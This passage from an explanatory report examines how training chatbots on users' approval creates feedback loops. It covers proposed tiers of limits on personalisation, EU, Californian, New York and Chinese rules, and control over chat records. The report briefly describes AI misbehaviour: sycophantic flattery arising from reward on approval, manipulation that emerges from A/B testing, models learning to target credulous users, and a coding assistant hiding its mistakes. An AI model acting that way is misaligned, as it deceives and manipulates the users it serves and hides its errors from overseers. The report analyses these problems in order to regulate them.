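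The Oxford group hopes that researchers will eventually check a model's internal mechanisms directly. If researchers knew which internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every update instead of sampling thousands of prompts. Existing methods assume that the model stays the same, and the group says the necessary tools don't exist yet. Another difficulty is that a change in a mechanism could be good or bad. In the October experiments, the weights behind sycophancy also helped models accept good corrections.

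### Bounds on personalisation

Before Hannah Rose Kirk led the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, she and her colleagues proposed limits on personalisation in *Personalisation within bounds*. They started from the view that personalisation has real benefits. People could get useful answers with less effort and have more say in how an assistant behaves, and some would value the companionship. Personalisation could also make models more accessible to groups they currently serve badly, and let more people take part in deciding what models learn.

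Their list of risks includes dependence, the reinforcement of existing biases, intrusive profiling and the loss of privacy. Across society, they also expected unequal access and more polarisation. Several items appear in some form as both benefits and risks. A lonely person may come to depend on an AI companion that comforts them, and the information that lets a model accommodate someone's needs may also show that they are easy to manipulate.

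The proposal divides authority into three tiers. Governments set limits that no company or user can remove, such as a ban on illegal content. Within those limits, an organisation that provides a model can add its own restrictions or requirements. Users can then personalise whatever remains. For example, a user could ask for blunt criticism or a particular dialect, but not for instructions that the law forbids.

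One objection to the middle tier is that it lets a company decide what is good for its users. A rule against "unhealthy dependence" requires someone to decide when attachment becomes unhealthy. The users who petitioned to keep GPT-4o and the critics who thought it harmful would disagree about when that happens, and Carroll and colleagues' work offers no neutral way to settle such a dispute.

Without bounds, however, the company still makes the decision when it chooses a reward. Outsiders can read a published bound and argue with it, whereas they seldom see the weight given to a thumbs-up. Publication doesn't guarantee compliance. OpenAI had already published a rule against sycophancy when it released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

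Bounds on individual replies can also miss a relationship that builds up slowly, such as people's attachment to the moderately relationship-seeking chatbot in Kirk's later trial. To detect this, a company would have to track how people's use changed over months, which means collecting more information about them.

### What the law reaches

Existing law covers some of the data that enters the loop and some of the loop's outputs. None of the rules below limits how much a company may reward a model for users' approval.

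| Rule | Date | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Biased outputs that return as inputs to high-risk systems that keep learning | Most ordinary chatbots |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Manipulation that causes significant harm | Mild flattery and slow dependence |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Replies about suicide, and long sessions with children | Training on users' reactions |
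| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Detection of suicidal thoughts, and reminders to all users | Training on users' reactions |
| China's draft rules on humanlike AI | Published for comment in December 2025 | Addictive design, long sessions and consent to training | Products that don't imitate human company |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing these feedback loops directly. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Providers must, as far as possible, prevent biased outputs from feeding back into the system's later inputs, and must mitigate any such loops that remain. For example, if a hiring system ranks certain applicants low, employers never interview them, and the next round of data contains no evidence that they would have done well.

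It is less clear how the clause would apply to flattery. If a chatbot makes a user more confident and the user then gives it a thumbs-up, the chatbot has influenced its own future input, but a court would have to decide whether its replies were "biased" in the clause's sense. Most conversations with a general assistant would fall outside the high-risk category anyway, because the category depends mainly on use and includes systems for hiring, education and access to essential services.

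A company might also argue that retraining in batches isn't "continuing to learn", since each released version stays fixed. Under Article 43 of the same law, providers of learning systems don't need a new assessment for changes that they specified in advance and documented at the first one. In effect, the provider proposes its own limit on drift. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify further legal shortcomings in Article 15's robustness provisions.

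These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to July 2026, postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 and systems embedded in other products until 2 August 2028. Providers will also have to monitor their systems after sale, partly because some keep learning, according to the law's preamble, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer. They must report serious incidents such as a death or serious damage to health, but a gradual loss of independence would be unlikely to qualify.

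Article 5 applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as high-risk systems. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban on manipulation covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if those techniques both have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

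The words "or the effect" matter because a feedback loop can produce manipulation that nobody intended. A company could still dispute whether a technique that emerged from training was "purposefully" manipulative. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a chatbot that uses manipulative and deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm. Its provider should take proportionate precautions before release, such as safe design, restrictions on use and controls for users. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe.

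A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Gameable users don't always belong to these groups. A lonely adult or someone who trusts everything a chatbot says may belong to none of them, although a person in a psychotic episode might count as disabled. A model that had learned to target credulous people could therefore fall outside this ban, and the general ban would cover it only if the harm was significant.

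California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant with memory might fit that definition. Operators must have a procedure for preventing replies that encourage suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a child, the chatbot must by default suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

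An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that clause. Under the law that passed, a company may still train a companion chatbot to maximise return visits, provided it follows the rules on disclosure, children and conversations about suicide.

New York's law defines an AI companion partly by its use of stored information to personalise conversations and keep people engaged, but doesn't restrict that use. Operators must look for signs of suicidal thoughts, direct users to help, and regularly remind users of all ages that they aren't talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In Cheng's experiments, labelling advice as coming from an AI didn't make flattery less influential, so reminders of this kind may do little against sycophancy.

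China's draft went further in regulating design and training. It would have barred providers from aiming to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce addiction. The service would have had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also have needed separate consent to train on users' conversations, and would have had to let users delete their chat history. A rule about a company's aims is hard to enforce when harmful behaviour emerges from an A/B test, as GPT-4o's did. The draft covered only humanlike interaction, so it would not have applied to a coding assistant that learned to hide its mistakes.

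### Regulating a model that keeps changing

Later laws may have to deal with systems that routinely change after sale. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that current rules often treat a model as a finished product. The EU and California, for example, decide which models need extra oversight by the computing power used in training. That figure is less informative if a model can gain abilities from its users afterwards. If each user's version develops separately, regulators could face at least as many models as users.

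Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may not know how to detect or prevent it, while the developer, which has the expertise, has lost some of its control over the model. Rules that regulate the developer's general conduct instead of a particular model would face the same problem.

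Shifting responsibility towards users makes more sense for models trained for one person or organisation than for the pooled models that most people use now. With a pooled model, the company still chooses the reward, collects the reactions and approves each release. A user who clicks thumbs-up on bad advice contributes to the next version but doesn't control it, so there is little reason to make that shift yet.

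Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, inspection of individual users' versions, and limits on how developers let models change. Inspecting each version could seriously invade people's privacy, because a personalised model reflects what its user has told it. Limiting changes avoids some of that intrusion but requires a way to tell harmful learning from useful learning in advance. He thinks it is too early to say which approach would work, because that depends on where companies store the learned changes and how easily users can add harmful ones.

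### Who controls the records

A feedback loop depends on records of conversations and reactions, so control over those records is another way to limit it. Users can easily override current consent settings by accident, since a single thumbs-up in ChatGPT can cancel an opt-out. Asking users at that moment whether to share the conversation or only the rating would make the choice clearer. The company would probably get less data, and the people who agreed to share might not be representative of all users.

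The European Commission notes that European data protection law applies alongside the AI Act. Under data protection law, a company that relies on consent must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. The ChatGPT interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied fits poorly with that principle, because users couldn't change a rating after submitting it.

Deletion works best before a company trains a model on the data. The company can erase a conversation, a rating or a stored note, though Bogen's team found that some systems kept memories after confirming their deletion. Once a conversation has helped to change a model's weights, the company has no reliable way to remove its effect. The company could in principle retrain from an earlier version without that conversation, but could hardly do this for every request. Short retention periods would reduce the number of conversations at risk, but would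 also make it harder to investigate harm that emerged years later, when the transcript might be the only evidence.

Portability, the right to take one's data to another service, makes it easier for users to leave a company that has stored memories of them. In Europe the right covers information that a person provided, which regulators take to include records of their activity, but not what a company has inferred. A user could move their chats and ratings to a competitor but might have to leave behind the old assistant's conclusions about them. Transferring the data also gives the new company a detailed history from the first day, including any signs that the user is easy to manipulate.

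Users' records can also pass to another company without the users choosing to switch services. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' data was among the assets for sale. A buyer of an AI company might similarly want its chat histories for training or advertising. Users could keep their chats out of such a sale by deleting them in time, but anything the model had already learned from those chats would pass to the buyer with its weights.
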